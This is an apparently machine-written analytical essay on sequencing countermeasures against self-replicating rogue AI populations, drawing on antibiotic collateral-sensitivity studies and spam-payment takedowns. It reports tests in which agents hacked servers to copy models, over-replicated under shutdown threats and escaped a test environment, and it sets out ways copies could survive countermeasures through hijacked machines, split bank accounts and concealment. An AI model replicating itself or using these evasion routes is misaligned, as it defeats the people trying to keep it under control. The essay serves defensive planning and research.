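# Ordering countermeasures against self-replicating AI so that adapting to one gives no protection from the next

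## Self-replicating AI populations and the proposed countermeasures

A rogue population is a set of AI agents that run without any operator's authorisation and can set up more agents. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it take actions such as running commands, moving files, sending messages and spending money. Each running agent in the population, together with its model, its tools and the computer it runs on, counts as one copy. A countermeasure is an action that removes copies or prevents new ones, and a strike is a countermeasure considered as one step in a sequence.

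Defenders facing such a population would have several countermeasures, from closing cloud accounts to freezing funds. The copies that survived the first would mostly be those with some protection against it, and the same protection might also work against the second. Nobody appears to have published a method for ordering countermeasures against an AI population so that this does not happen. Biologists have studied the problem for drugs and pesticides, and police and security firms have met it when taking down fraud rings and botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Since 2025 there have also been tests and incidents with AI agents that can be compared with those older cases.

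### What a copy needs

To persist, a copy needs the model's weights, compute to run them on, money or stolen access to get it, a network connection, and enough concealment that nobody switches it off. The weights are the numbers that training produces, stored as a file. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the largest open models at about one terabyte, and argues that states may have no feasible way to prove to one another that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the processors that AI runs on, but by Barnett's account a cluster of only a few can then run it.

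A smaller open model can run on one GPU, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) gives a cloud price of one to two dollars an hour. A copy that rented its own GPU at that rate would have to earn roughly 700 to 1,450 dollars a month. Cryptocurrency is one obvious way to hold and spend such earnings. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) treats acquiring cryptocurrency as virtually the same as acquiring resources in general, which is why evaluators have tested whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. A copy on a hijacked machine pays no rent, but it lasts only until the owner notices it.

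A replica needs its network connection more to spread and earn money than to keep running. In Air and colleagues' tests, the replicas ran the model locally and depended on nothing outside the machine once the files had arrived.

### The threat model

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do unaided, gave an early working definition of self-replicating AI in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). An agent capable of "autonomous replication and adaptation" could make money, use it to buy computing power, create more copies of itself and cope with new obstacles. The definition does not require the agent to be able to steal its own weights, because METR wanted the measure to remain useful after somebody had leaked or stolen them.

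In November 2024 METR followed with *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, as Air and colleagues summarise it, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but not one running on small, scattered clusters that nobody has identified, whether the agent rents them or has hijacked them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's work, calls server shutdowns ineffective once replication is reliable. That is too strong, since shutting down a server still removes the copy on it, but copies elsewhere keep running. The survey adds that copies which hide better, earn more or resist interference will outcompete the rest.

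In 2024 this was a forecast, and no published test had taken a model through the whole sequence.

### What tests have shown since

RepliBench, a test suite that Black and colleagues published in 2025, divides replication into four groups of skills: obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing a model on new compute, and persisting there. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, counting a task as passed if any of ten attempts succeeded. The suite scored each skill separately, however, and a model that can do every step may still fail to complete them in sequence. Pan and colleagues tested some of the steps together in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). An open model with 32 billion parameters copied itself in 70% of trials,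 though the researchers had given it direct access to the destination machine.

Unlike those tests of ability, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined what agents do when nobody tells them to replicate. The researchers put 21 models in charge of a service on a realistic computing cluster and gave them ordinary operational goals. The agents had to keep response times under 50 milliseconds as load rose and fell in one setting, and keep the service going under threat of termination in the other. Adding replicas was a legitimate way to meet these goals, so a trial counted as overshooting only if it had more replicas than the task required. More than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency to overshoot. Across ten trials of the load test, Qwen-2.5-72b created 66 replicas and overshot every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 completed every trial with a total of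 20 and never overshot.

Adding a shutdown threat to the load test did not increase overuse in any of the four models tried. The share of trials with overuse fell from 60% to 20% for o4-mini and from 100% to 70% for Qwen3-32b, and it stayed at zero for two Claude models. Yet across all their experiments, Zhang and colleagues conclude that survival pressure may also trigger aggressive replication. The load test had only ten trials per model, and its agents were scaling up a service they had permission to manage, which is very different from installing themselves on someone else's hardware. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, have since added a scenario with persistent termination threats to the Shanghai AI Laboratory's wider risk assessment.

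Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, ran what they believe is the first test to combine hacking with copying a complete model. They gave the agent a single prompt to break into a target server and install the model and its supporting software there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. Qwen3.6-27B, an open model that fits on one GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), and the larger Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9 of 47 (19%). These rates exclude refusals, which were common. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 had an 81% success rate, compared with 6% for Opus 4, which is nine months older. Neither Claude model had access to its own weights, so both installed Qwen's.

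The new copies could also make copies. With the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 9% at the second step and 6% at the third, so a chain of three steps would succeed about once in a thousand tries if each copy had only one attempt, but a copy can try again. In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

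Air and colleagues acknowledge that their test conditions made replication easier. They built the target applications, planted one easily exploited flaw in each, and left out the firewalls and intrusion detection that a real deployment would have. They also left login credentials where real applications rarely keep them. In the prompt, they named the target and instructed the agent to replicate. Outside the laboratory, an agent would first have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, which Air and colleagues think is probably the main bottleneck.

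These results also don't show that an AI would try to replicate without being told to, or that a population of copies would grow. Air and colleagues report that success on the UK AI Security Institute's replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that the institute recorded no spontaneous attempts. A population grows only if each copy, on average, establishes more than one further copy before somebody removes it, and none of the tests measured that number with a working defence in place.

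Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, from September 2026, describes agents that got onto the internet without permission, including the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July and into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI company. None of the cases it covers is a population that obtained its own compute and kept itself going. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told reporters that the agents had done what their training rewarded, in badly secured test environments. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks a swarm of agents capable of taking over the internet could be six to twelve months away. Both may be right, since Misra's explanation of these incidents does not rule out a more capable swarm next year.

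### The search for a global off switch

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the American policy research organisation RAND, examined whether a single act by one government could end an AI population that had established itself around the world. He assumed an extreme case, in which a globally distributed AI threatened human survival or the continuity of government, and chose three options that the United States might in principle carry out alone and at short notice.

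The most drastic countermeasure is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 detonations. Ordinary building materials would shield much of the equipment inside, and other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would also be difficult, because networks meet at more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 submarine cables are active or planned. Even a successful shutdown would contain the AI without removing it. His last option is to release specialised AI tools that either crowd the rogue system out of computing resources or find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative and might escape control.

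Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a rogue AI that has already spread worldwide, that governments need to coordinate and plan before a crisis, and that the lack of a cure makes prevention more important. He also recommends layering the options, since none is enough alone and several together would constrain the AI more than any one would, but he warns that even this might not be enough. His sketch starts with the AI tools, then internet shutdown measures, and finally the nuclear option. That order is based on how much damage each option would do to everyone else, not on whether an AI that survived one would be better or worse able to withstand the next.

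Vermeer set aside more local measures, such as cutting power to data centres. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examined that measure and found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power quickly. They would first have to locate the hardware, and on-site backup power might then keep it running, as it did for data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. Local measures seem to have the same weakness as global ones when used alone.

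### Five countermeasures

Five of the more local measures are plausible candidates for a sequence.

- Compute denial keeps copies away from processors that can run the model. It covers refusing to sell or rent the hardware, powering it down, and taking back machines that copies have hijacked.
- Cloud account termination closes the accounts through which copies rent machines, and the copies running under those accounts stop. The provider's hardware remains available to anyone who can open another account.
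- A financial freeze stops copies from receiving, holding or spending money, through banks, payment firms or cryptocurrency exchanges. It removes no copy on the day, and takes effect as bills fall due.
- Network blocking cuts traffic to and from the addresses that copies use. A blocked copy may go on running, but it can no longer spread, earn or coordinate over the blocked routes.
- Detection signatures are recognisable traces of a copy, in its files, its processes or its traffic, which security software can search for. A signature removes nothing by itself, but it shows the owner of a machine what to delete.

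### Why removing most copies can fail

In biology, evolutionary rescue is the recovery of a declining population whose resistant members multiply before it dies out. Suppose, for illustration, that a culture holds a billion bacteria and that one in every hundred million carries a mutation that protects it from an antibiotic. The drug kills 99.999999% of the population, leaving ten cells. If those ten and their descendants divide once an hour, the culture is back to a billion in about 27 hours. Nearly every cell is now resistant, so a second dose of the same drug has almost no effect. Insect populations become resistant in the same way, but more slowly, when farmers spray the same insecticide season after season.

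A strike on a rogue population could fail in the same way, and failure is much more likely when the population is large. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of surviving the strike, the chance that at least one of *N* copies survives is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If *p* is one in ten thousand, again only for illustration, the same strike leaves at least one survivor about 10% of the time against 1,000 copies, about 63% against 10,000, and more than 99% against 50,000.

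Independence is a doubtful assumption for software, because copies with identical weights and instructions might all survive a strike or all succumb to it. But the replicas in the Palisade tests differed in their file locations and startup scripts, so a signature built on one replica's layout could miss the next. At least part of that variety arose because the researchers changed these settings between experiments. In a minority of successful runs, though, the agent, unprompted, downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine. It is unclear whether such differences would pass from copy to copy, as a mutation does.

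To rescue the population, the copies that survive a strike must establish new copies faster than defenders remove them. If only a handful survive, they can disappear through bad luck, such as an unpaid bill or a server crash. The period just after a strike is therefore a promising time for another one, and cancer researchers have developed this idea into a proposed treatment called extinction therapy. The second strike has to work on the copies that survived the first, and the number of copies it would have removed from the original population is a poor guide to whether it will.

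## What it means for two countermeasures to overlap

Two countermeasures, A and B, overlap to the extent that the copies that survive A are the ones that would also survive B. The overlap ratio measures this as the share of A's survivors that also survive B, divided by the share of untreated copies that survive B.

If the ratio is above one, surviving A makes a copy more likely to survive B, which biologists call cross-resistance. If it is one, the countermeasures are independent, and A's survivors do no better or worse against B than copies that were never exposed to A. If it is below one, surviving A makes a copy less likely to survive B, which biologists call collateral sensitivity. This is the best case for a defender. Two countermeasures are non-overlapping if their ratio is one or less.

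In a hypothetical population of 10,000 copies, A and B each leave 10% when used alone. If they are independent, A leaves 1,000 copies and B then leaves 10% of those, or 100. With an overlap ratio of 8, B leaves 80% of A's survivors, or 800. B would therefore remove 90% of the copies in a test on fresh ones, but only 20% of those that had survived A. A ratio of 0.2 would leave 20 copies. The ratio cannot exceed 10 in this example, because at 10 every copy that survives A also survives B.

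In general, if *a* is the share of copies that survive A alone, *b* the share that survive B alone and *r* the overlap ratio, the two strikes leave *N* × *a* × *b* × *r* of *N* copies. A weak countermeasure can therefore be the better second strike. One that leaves 30% of untreated copies and has an overlap ratio of 1 with A would leave 300 of A's 1,000 survivors, whereas B would leave 800.

If the copies stay as they are throughout, the ratio is the same in both directions, and A followed by B leaves as many copies as B followed by A. Order matters when copies change or multiply between strikes, as bacteria do between doses.

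### Layers, escalation and variety

Low overlap is different from layered defence, which means using many measures so that one catches what another misses, as in Vermeer's advice to combine his three global options. The number of layers is a poor guide to their overlap, because the layers can fail for the same reason. If three layers each let through 10% of 10,000 copies and fail independently, about ten copies get past all three, but 1,000 get past if the same weakness lets the same copies through each time.

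Escalation means ordering measures by severity, as Vermeer's sketch does, but a more severe measure may only repeat the previous one on a larger scale. If a cloud company closes a thousand suspicious accounts and then ten thousand a week later, copies of the AI on hijacked machines survive both rounds.

Countermeasures can overlap heavily even when they involve different agencies and technologies. A court might freeze bank accounts, an exchange might freeze cryptocurrency, and a cloud company might cut off customers whose cards fail, but all three measures work only on copies that pay for their compute. Two measures at a single cloud company can overlap very little. Its account closures miss copies that run on other customers' hijacked machines, but a scan of those machines might find them.

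### Collateral sensitivity in the laboratory

Microbiologists have known since the 1950s that bacteria resistant to one drug can be unusually sensitive to another, but the idea never received much attention, the biologist Morten Sommer told Medical Xpress (2013). In *Use of collateral sensitivity networks to design drug cycling protocols*, Imamovic and Sommer (2013) evolved resistance in the bacterium *E. coli* to 23 antibiotics in clinical use and mapped how resistance to each affected sensitivity to the others. From the map they identified hundreds of sets of drugs that doctors might use in turn. Alternating one pair, gentamicin and cefuroxime, selected against resistance to either drug. After a switch to the second drug in such a pair, ordinary cells outcompete mutants that resist the first but are more sensitive to the second, so the first drug can work again later.

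In *Alternating antibiotic treatments constrain evolutionary paths to multidrug resistance*, Kim, Lieberman and Kishony (2014) followed 120 populations of *Staphylococcus aureus* for 22 days. Some populations received a single drug, some a mixture of two, and others two drugs on alternate days. Each day the researchers carried forward the bacteria that had grown at the highest drug concentration. In all three drug pairs, alternation slowed the rise of resistance to one drug, by 40%, 41% and 54% compared with the same number of days on that drug alone, but did not slow resistance to the other.

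To find out why, Kim and colleagues isolated about 40 mutants resistant to each drug and tested them on the other two. Most trimethoprim-resistant mutants were more sensitive to ciprofloxacin, but ciprofloxacin-resistant mutants were not, on average, more sensitive to trimethoprim. Alternating these two drugs slowed only trimethoprim resistance. Across all the pairs, the mutants' average sensitivities correctly predicted whether alternation would slow resistance in five of six cases.

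However, in 14 of the 20 populations that alternated between trimethoprim and ciprofloxacin, the bacteria acquired mutations in the gene *rsbW* that gave them weak resistance to both drugs, compared with only one of the 20 populations that received either drug alone. By working against bacteria with strong protection from one drug, alternation had favoured bacteria with a little protection from both. A sequence of strikes might likewise favour members of a rogue population that have a little protection from each strike.

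These experiments measured the concentration of a drug needed to stop bacteria growing, rather than the share of cells that survived a fixed dose, so they indicate whether a ratio is likely to be above or below one, but not its value. Kim and colleagues also measured how fast resistance rose, whereas defenders would want to eradicate a rogue population.

*Optimization of sequential therapies to maximize extinction of resistant bacteria* (Molina-Hernández, Cuesta and colleagues, 2026) uses a computer model to study eradication with two drugs given in sequence. The simulated cells are susceptible to both drugs, resistant to one, or resistant to both. Each drug halves susceptible cells' reproduction rate, too little for either drug alone to wipe out the population. A cell resistant to the current drug reproduces normally, but when treatment switches to the other drug, collateral sensitivity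 cuts its rate to 2.5% of normal.

The researchers ran 10,000 simulations of each schedule. Treatment lasted 100 units of time, where one unit is the average time an unhindered cell takes to divide. When switches came less than 20 units apart, each switch had almost no chance of causing extinction. Few cells had had time to become resistant to the current drug, so few were especially vulnerable to the next, and the susceptible cells kept the population going. With longer intervals, resistant cells took over before the switch, so nearly all the cells were especially vulnerable to the next drug. The chance of extinction by the end of treatment peaked when switches came 50 or 100 units apart.

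Each switch between drugs has roughly the same, independent chance *p* of eradicating the population, so *n* switches have a chance of about 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. More switches help, but a longer treatment also gives cells more time to become resistant to both drugs. With 95 cells resistant to the current drug and two susceptible cells, the next switch has about a 55% chance of causing extinction. Adding one cell that resists both drugs reduces the chance to about 26%.

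The effect also depended on very strong collateral sensitivity. If vulnerable cells reproduced at more than about 15% of the normal rate after a switch, instead of 2.5%, extinction almost never happened. Drugs strong enough to cut reproduction to a tenth of normal wiped out most populations whatever the schedule, even without collateral sensitivity. The choice of sequence therefore matters most when each drug is weak on its own. The simulated populations also had only about 100 cells at most, and a larger population would be more likely to contain a cell that resists both drugs.

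Molina-Hernández and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity must run in both directions. *Design principles of collateral sensitivity-based dosing strategies* (Aulin, Liakopoulos and colleagues, 2021) uses a different model and finds that one-way sensitivity can be enough to suppress resistance, though the order of the drugs then becomes critical. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the first model gives both drugs identical effects and so doesn't cover one-way pairs. One-way sensitivity matters to defenders because, with countermeasures as different as a financial freeze and a network block, adapting to either one is unlikely to have the same effect on vulnerability to the other. A defender who plans to use each measure once needs collateral sensitivity only from the first to the second.

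### Why an average ratio can mislead

All of this depends on survivors of the first drug having the same weakness each time. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019) tested this assumption in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*. They grew 60 separate populations of *E. coli* from one parent strain, exposed them all to the antibiotic cefotaxime over ten daily rounds, then tested each population on eight other antibiotics.

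With three of the eight drugs, some populations had become more sensitive and others more resistant. Collateral sensitivity was also rare. Even with ticarcillin/clavulanate, the combination where it was most common, its estimated probability was only one in 30. The researchers sequenced 12 of the populations and found four different changes in the main resistance gene, but half of the 12 had no change in that gene. One of the changes appeared in only one population, which had become more sensitive to three drugs, while the other 11 had become more resistant to those drugs or showed no significant difference.

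Nichol and colleagues also modelled evolution under 15 antibiotics, which makes 225 ordered pairs. In 28 pairs, resistance to the first drug always came with sensitivity to the second. In 94 it always came with cross-resistance, and in 88 it could come with either. If researchers ran the experiment once and picked a pair that appeared to show collateral sensitivity, they should expect the first drug to cause cross-resistance to the second about 51% of the time. All 15 drugs are beta-lactams, so this figure may be too pessimistic for less closely related drugs. But the laboratory experiment included drugs from other families, and collateral sensitivity was rare with those too.

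An average overlap ratio would have the same problem. Suppose the ratio for A and B is 0.1 in nine outbreaks out of ten and 8 in the tenth. The average is 0.89, so the pair would count as non-overlapping. If A and B would each leave 10% of 10,000 copies when used alone, using both leaves ten copies in nine of the outbreaks and 800 in the tenth. A defender facing a single outbreak needs to know the probability of the bad case, which the average doesn't show. Nichol and colleagues similarly recommend that medical researchers estimate the probability that one drug causes sensitivity to another.

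The result can also depend on which organism evolves and under what conditions. Chauhan, Enkvist and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary trajectories determine feasibility of collateral sensitivity-based antibiotic treatment strategies*, evolved resistance to ciprofloxacin in six species and tested the survivors with gentamicin. In *E. coli*, 43 of 150 isolates had become more sensitive to gentamicin, as had eight of nine lineages in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. In *Acinetobacter baumannii*, none had become more sensitive, and six of nine were more resistant.

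The weakness also did not always last. The sensitive *E. coli* took about 34 minutes to double, compared with 23 for the others, so any mutation that restored their growth had an advantage. After 100 generations without antibiotics, 15 of 30 lineages were growing faster, and nine of those had partly or wholly lost their sensitivity to gentamicin. In a separate experiment with five resistant strains, *Evolutionary Instability of Collateral Susceptibility Networks in Ciprofloxacin-Resistant Clinical Escherichia coli Strains* reports that most such effects had disappeared after 300 generations. Likewise, an overlap ratio measured on copies of one AI model may not hold for another model, or for the same population a month later.

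### Grouping countermeasures by mode of action

There are too many insecticides for anyone to test every pair, so insecticide managers class them by mode of action, meaning the part of the insect's biology that the product attacks. The Insecticide Resistance Action Committee, an industry body, maintains a list of numbered groups, and many product labels carry the number. DDT and the pyrethroids, for example, both act on sodium channels in the insect's nerves, and a single mutation in the channel can protect against both. A farmer who replaced one with the other would still be selecting for the same mutation. The usual advice is to treat the next generation of insects with a product from another group.

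Drugs in the same class often overlap. *Collateral sensitivity networks reveal evolutionary instability and novel treatment strategies* describes lung cancer cells that became resistant to one drug and showed considerable cross-resistance to the other drugs in its family, which all have the same target.

The fact that two drugs belong to different classes is weaker evidence that they don't overlap. *Time-programmable drug dosing allows the manipulation, suppression and reversal* reports that alternating antibiotics from different classes for 24 days left some *E. coli* populations resistant to both, even though researchers had chosen the drugs to minimise cross-resistance. Those populations may have evolved two separate defences, but a single defence can also work against several classes. Bacteria have pumps that expel many kinds of drug, and insects have enzymes that break down many kinds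 of insecticide. When Chauhan and colleagues tested ten of their ciprofloxacin-resistant *E. coli* isolates on 23 antibiotics, at least half were also more resistant to certain drugs that attack cell walls, protein production or folic acid production, although ciprofloxacin attacks none of these.

An equivalent scheme for AI agents would class countermeasures by what a copy loses, and would ignore who applies them and with what technology. It might look like this:

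| What the copy loses | Countermeasures in the class |
|---|---|
| Compute that it pays for | Cloud account termination, financial freezes, refusal to sell or rent processors |
| The machine itself | Cutting the power |
| Its network connection | Blocking the addresses it uses |
| Its hiding place on someone else's machine | Detection signatures, taking back hijacked machines |

Grouping countermeasures by mode of action divides them differently from the earlier list of five. Cloud account termination and financial freezes fall into one class, while compute denial is spread over three. A planner who followed a freeze with account closures would use two items from the list but only one mode of action.

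It would be prudent to assume that the ratio within a class is well above one until somebody measures it. The ratio between classes is unknown. Most of these measures require somebody to recognise a copy first, so a copy that can pass for an ordinary customer or program might survive measures from several classes.

### Measuring the ratio for AI agents

No one appears to have published a test in which a population of AI agents faced one countermeasure and the survivors then faced another. The experiment would be simple to design, though expensive to run. On a closed network, researchers would set up a population whose copies varied in the ways that real ones might, and divide it at random into two groups. They would use A on one group and leave the other alone, then use B on both at the same time and compare the shares that survived B. Repeating the test with B first would show whether the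 ratio between the two groups' survival rates depended on the order.

Researchers would also have to define survival. Counting running copies would make a network block look useless, so counting the copies that could still establish another copy would be closer to what defenders care about. The timing of the count matters too, because financial freezes act slowly and almost every copy would still be running the next morning.

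The experiment would need many copies. Suppose each group has 1,000, 100 copies in the first group survive A, and about 100 of the untreated copies in the second survive B. If A and B are independent, about ten of A's 100 survivors should also survive B. With counts that small, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two survival rates under B runs from roughly 0.5 to 1.9. That would rule out a ratio of 8, but it would not distinguish mild cross-resistance from collateral sensitivity. For comparison, the Palisade team tested Qwen3.6-27B in 48 runs.

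To answer the objection from Nichol and colleagues, researchers would have to repeat the whole experiment with fresh populations and report how much the ratio varied. Larger groups would not be enough, because copies in one population may all share an adaptation. Even if 60 repeats produced no cross-resistance, the true chance of it occurring in a repeat could still be as high as about 5%. Researchers would also need to test different models separately and vary the delay between A and B, since survivors may keep changing.

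Studying records of real cases might take fewer resources than testing every pair of countermeasures on AI agents. Nichol and colleagues suggest that hospitals could pool tests of patients' bacteria from before and after treatment, and cloud companies, banks and security firms hold comparable records of fraud and botnet takedowns. But those records concern human criminals and ordinary malware, so they could only help researchers choose which pairs to test on AI agents first.

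Records from an actual AI outbreak would be more relevant, but they might lack untreated copies for comparison, because no defender would deliberately leave half a rogue population running. Staggered action might provide some of these copies. If a cloud company closed accounts one region at a time while security firms released a new detection signature everywhere, copies in the later regions would encounter the signature before the closures reached them. The comparison would last a few hours at most, and it would fail if those copies had already reacted to events elsewhere.

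## Cutting off compute, accounts and money

A population that loses compute, accounts or money has to find replacements, and the next countermeasure is most likely to work while it is still looking. There is almost no evidence on how long AI agents would take to replace a lost account or source of money, but there are good records of how long spammers, sellers of fake accounts and a sanctioned cryptocurrency exchange took to replace what they lost.

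### Compute denial

Customer checks are the simplest form of compute denial. Before renting out a processor, a cloud company verifies the customer's identity against documents or a payment card, compares it with a list of people to refuse, and turns away anyone who fails. A check at sign-up makes new copies of the AI harder to establish but doesn't remove existing ones, and its effect grows as existing rentals end. It misses copies that already have an account, those on hijacked machines, and those that have a person or registered company sign the contract for them. It therefore favours copies with a convincing identity, whether invented, stolen or borrowed from a willing human.

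One careless provider can undo the others' screening. Suppose each provider wrongly accepts 5% of rogue applicants and their mistakes are independent. A copy that applies to 20 providers has about a 64% chance of being accepted by at least one, and a copy that applies to 50 has about a 92% chance.

Refusals work better when companies share them, as card processors already do. According to GoDaddy, which sells payment processing, a processor that closes a merchant's account for fraud or too many disputed payments adds the business to Mastercard's MATCH list, which other processors use to screen applicants. A similar list of cloud customers would catch a copy that reapplied under the same name, but would do little against one that used a new name each time.

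Chip-level licensing would move the check from the customer to the processor. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed it in 2024. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, each chip would need a valid licence to run. If licences lasted a month, refusing to renew one would stop the chip within a month, wherever it was. Shorter licences would stop chips sooner, but they would also increase the risk of shutting down honest users whenever the renewal system failed.

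In September 2026 this was still a proposal. Versions of the technology exist, but the Center thinks they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to get around them. Countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would also have to coordinate to ensure that all such chips included the mechanism. Chips sold without it would presumably stay in use for years, and a copy doesn't need the newest hardware, since the smaller Qwen model in the Palisade tests ran on a single GPU. Licensing would therefore favour copies that use smaller models or older chips.

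It would also miss many copies on hijacked machines, because their owners would normally have valid licences. To stop one of these copies, the licensing authority would have to know which chip it was using and be willing to switch off the victim's hardware.

The emergency brakes that AI companies have built so far work on agents in their own systems. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI set up a procedure in which an AI monitor reads agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to anything dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That speed would help against agents about to escape, but not against copies already outside the company's systems.

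### Account termination

Account termination usually begins with one suspicious account. The provider looks for others that share its payment card, billing address, registration pattern or software, then closes the whole group and stops the machines those accounts rent. The closures can take minutes once the provider decides to act, but finding the group may take much longer.

Twitter's campaign against fake accounts gives some idea of how quickly sellers recover from mass closures. Researchers spent about 5,000 dollars on some 120,000 fake accounts from 27 sellers, and used them to work out the templates the sellers followed when registering accounts in bulk. The resulting classifier flagged millions of accounts. It found 95% of the fake accounts it was looking for, and fewer than one in 10,000 of those it flagged was genuine. Immediately after Twitter acted, 90% of the accounts the researchers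 bought were suspended on arrival, but two weeks later only 50% were.

The sellers may have changed how they registered accounts, or been selling ones the classifier had missed. In either case, accounts that didn't fit the known templates were more likely to survive the closures. The sellers did not raise their prices, which suggests that replacements were cheap.

Cloud companies have a similar problem with criminals who register accounts in bulk to mine cryptocurrency on free trials. Mining divides easily into small jobs, so a miner can use thousands of weak machines. A copy of the AI needs a machine powerful enough to run its model, which a free trial is unlikely to provide. A rogue population would probably have fewer accounts than a mining operation of the same size, but each account would need a way to pay, so the provider could also use payment details to link them.

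Instead of registering accounts, some criminals steal the digital keys that paying customers use to reach commercial AI models, and the customers get the bill. An agent that relied on a stolen key would need no GPU of its own. Once the provider noticed, it could cancel the key without closing the victim's account, and every agent using that key would lose access to the model.

MuleSoft, which is owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, it lets an operator halt a single request, an agent or a whole company account, partly by blocking the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but that can be true only of systems that check those credentials.

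Account termination also misses copies that look like ordinary customers. A cloud company has little reason to investigate a customer who pays on time and causes no complaints. Even an AI company monitoring its own agents can miss many attacks. Anthropic tested its monitoring ten times on 40 simulated attacks, and Axios reports that half were never caught and only eight were caught every time. If all 40 had been equally easy to detect, no more than about three should have escaped all ten tests. Repeating the check helped less than its average success rate would suggest, because the same attacks kept getting through.

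### Financial freezes

Before anyone can freeze a copy's money, an investigator has to find the account, often by buying something from the suspect and tracing the payment. A bank, card network or exchange then blocks the account, if it has the legal power and is willing to.

The best evidence on how this works comes from the spam trade. In 2011, 15 researchers looked for the weakest point in the business of selling medicines, replica watches and software through spam. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam emails, attempted 120 purchases from the advertised shops, and traced the 76 payments that were authorised. The shops could buy new domain names for about a dollar each and choose among thousands of hosting companies, but only 13 banks received the payments. Three of those banks served the sellers of more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

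Spammers also needed time to replace a bank. Opening a merchant account directly with a bank took days or weeks, and the researchers found no middleman who would provide one in less than five days. They suggested that the banks issuing American credit cards could refuse payments to the few banks that served spammers. Defenders could update a list of those banks faster than a spammer could find a new bank.

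Brand owners had begun to attack this weakness by complaining to the card networks, and McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Over two years the researchers placed 429 successful orders with 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs. Each program handled payments for many online shops and paid other people to advertise them. The researchers also obtained records of roughly 170 complaints. In each case the brand owner bought something from a shop, traced the merchant account and complained to the card network, which told the bank to act or face fines. All but a handful of the accounts disappeared within 30 days.

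Most programs switched banks after an account that had drawn complaints fell out of use. McCoy and colleagues followed 48 such cases. The researchers' next successful purchase went through a different bank in 33 cases and the same bank in five. In the other ten (21%), they made no further successful purchases, which was about as common for accounts without a complaint (18%). The main difference was that programs without a complaint were much more likely to stay with the same bank.

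The combined figures cover two trades with different results. Six of the 16 software accounts with complaints disappeared and the researchers made no further purchases afterward, compared with only four of the 32 pharmacy accounts. One software company had complained about every program that sold counterfeit software, and complained again whenever a program opened a new account. Within weeks people in the trade were writing that all the software programs had closed. The pharmacy complaints were less thorough, but that trade was also larger and more profitable, so persistence may not explain the whole difference.

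Defenders do not always have to change their method. In the software campaign, the company used the same countermeasure repeatedly, and it worked because each new account took time and money to get. A program that lost an account could also lose the revenue the bank was holding back to cover refunds, sometimes more than a million dollars.

In 13 of the 33 moves to a different bank, the next purchase went through an account that the researchers had seen before, so those programs apparently didn't have to wait for a bank to approve them. One pharmacy program, 33Drugs, had used accounts at several banks at once, which cost more but meant that no single closure could stop its sales. Similarly, AI copies that have spread their money across several banks are more likely to survive a financial freeze than those that haven't.

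Other adaptations made the accounts harder to find or to complain about:

- Programs tried to screen out investigators by telephoning customers, asking for identity documents and refusing certain cards. McCoy, in *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, later described rogue payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.
- Two software programs stopped selling the complaining company's products but kept selling counterfeits of other brands. The company then had no grounds for a complaint, and their banks went on serving them.
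- Pharmacy programs disguised what they were selling. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by the last two months of the study close to 70% carried a false one.

Many of these changes were costly. After one program began asking new customers for photo identification, a person who advertised for it complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. False category codes broke the card networks' rules, so anyone could report the accounts that used them, and banks closed many of these accounts as soon as they found out. In that respect, using false codes resembled collateral sensitivity, because adapting to one kind of complaint made the program more vulnerable to another.

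Newer fraud networks put more effort into concealment. Recorded Future's *Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience* describes scammers whose main aim is to hide the link between the websites victims see and the merchant accounts that take their money. A rogue population would gain from the same separation, because an investigator who found one copy would not learn which account paid for it.

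Spammers depended on Visa and Mastercard because ordinary Western shoppers paid by card, and the programs that tried to switch to Bitcoin or PayPal had little success. A copy selling to the same shoppers would have the same weakness. But a copy could avoid a block on card payments entirely by working for businesses that paid in cryptocurrency and renting processors from a company that accepted it.

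### Which tokens can be frozen

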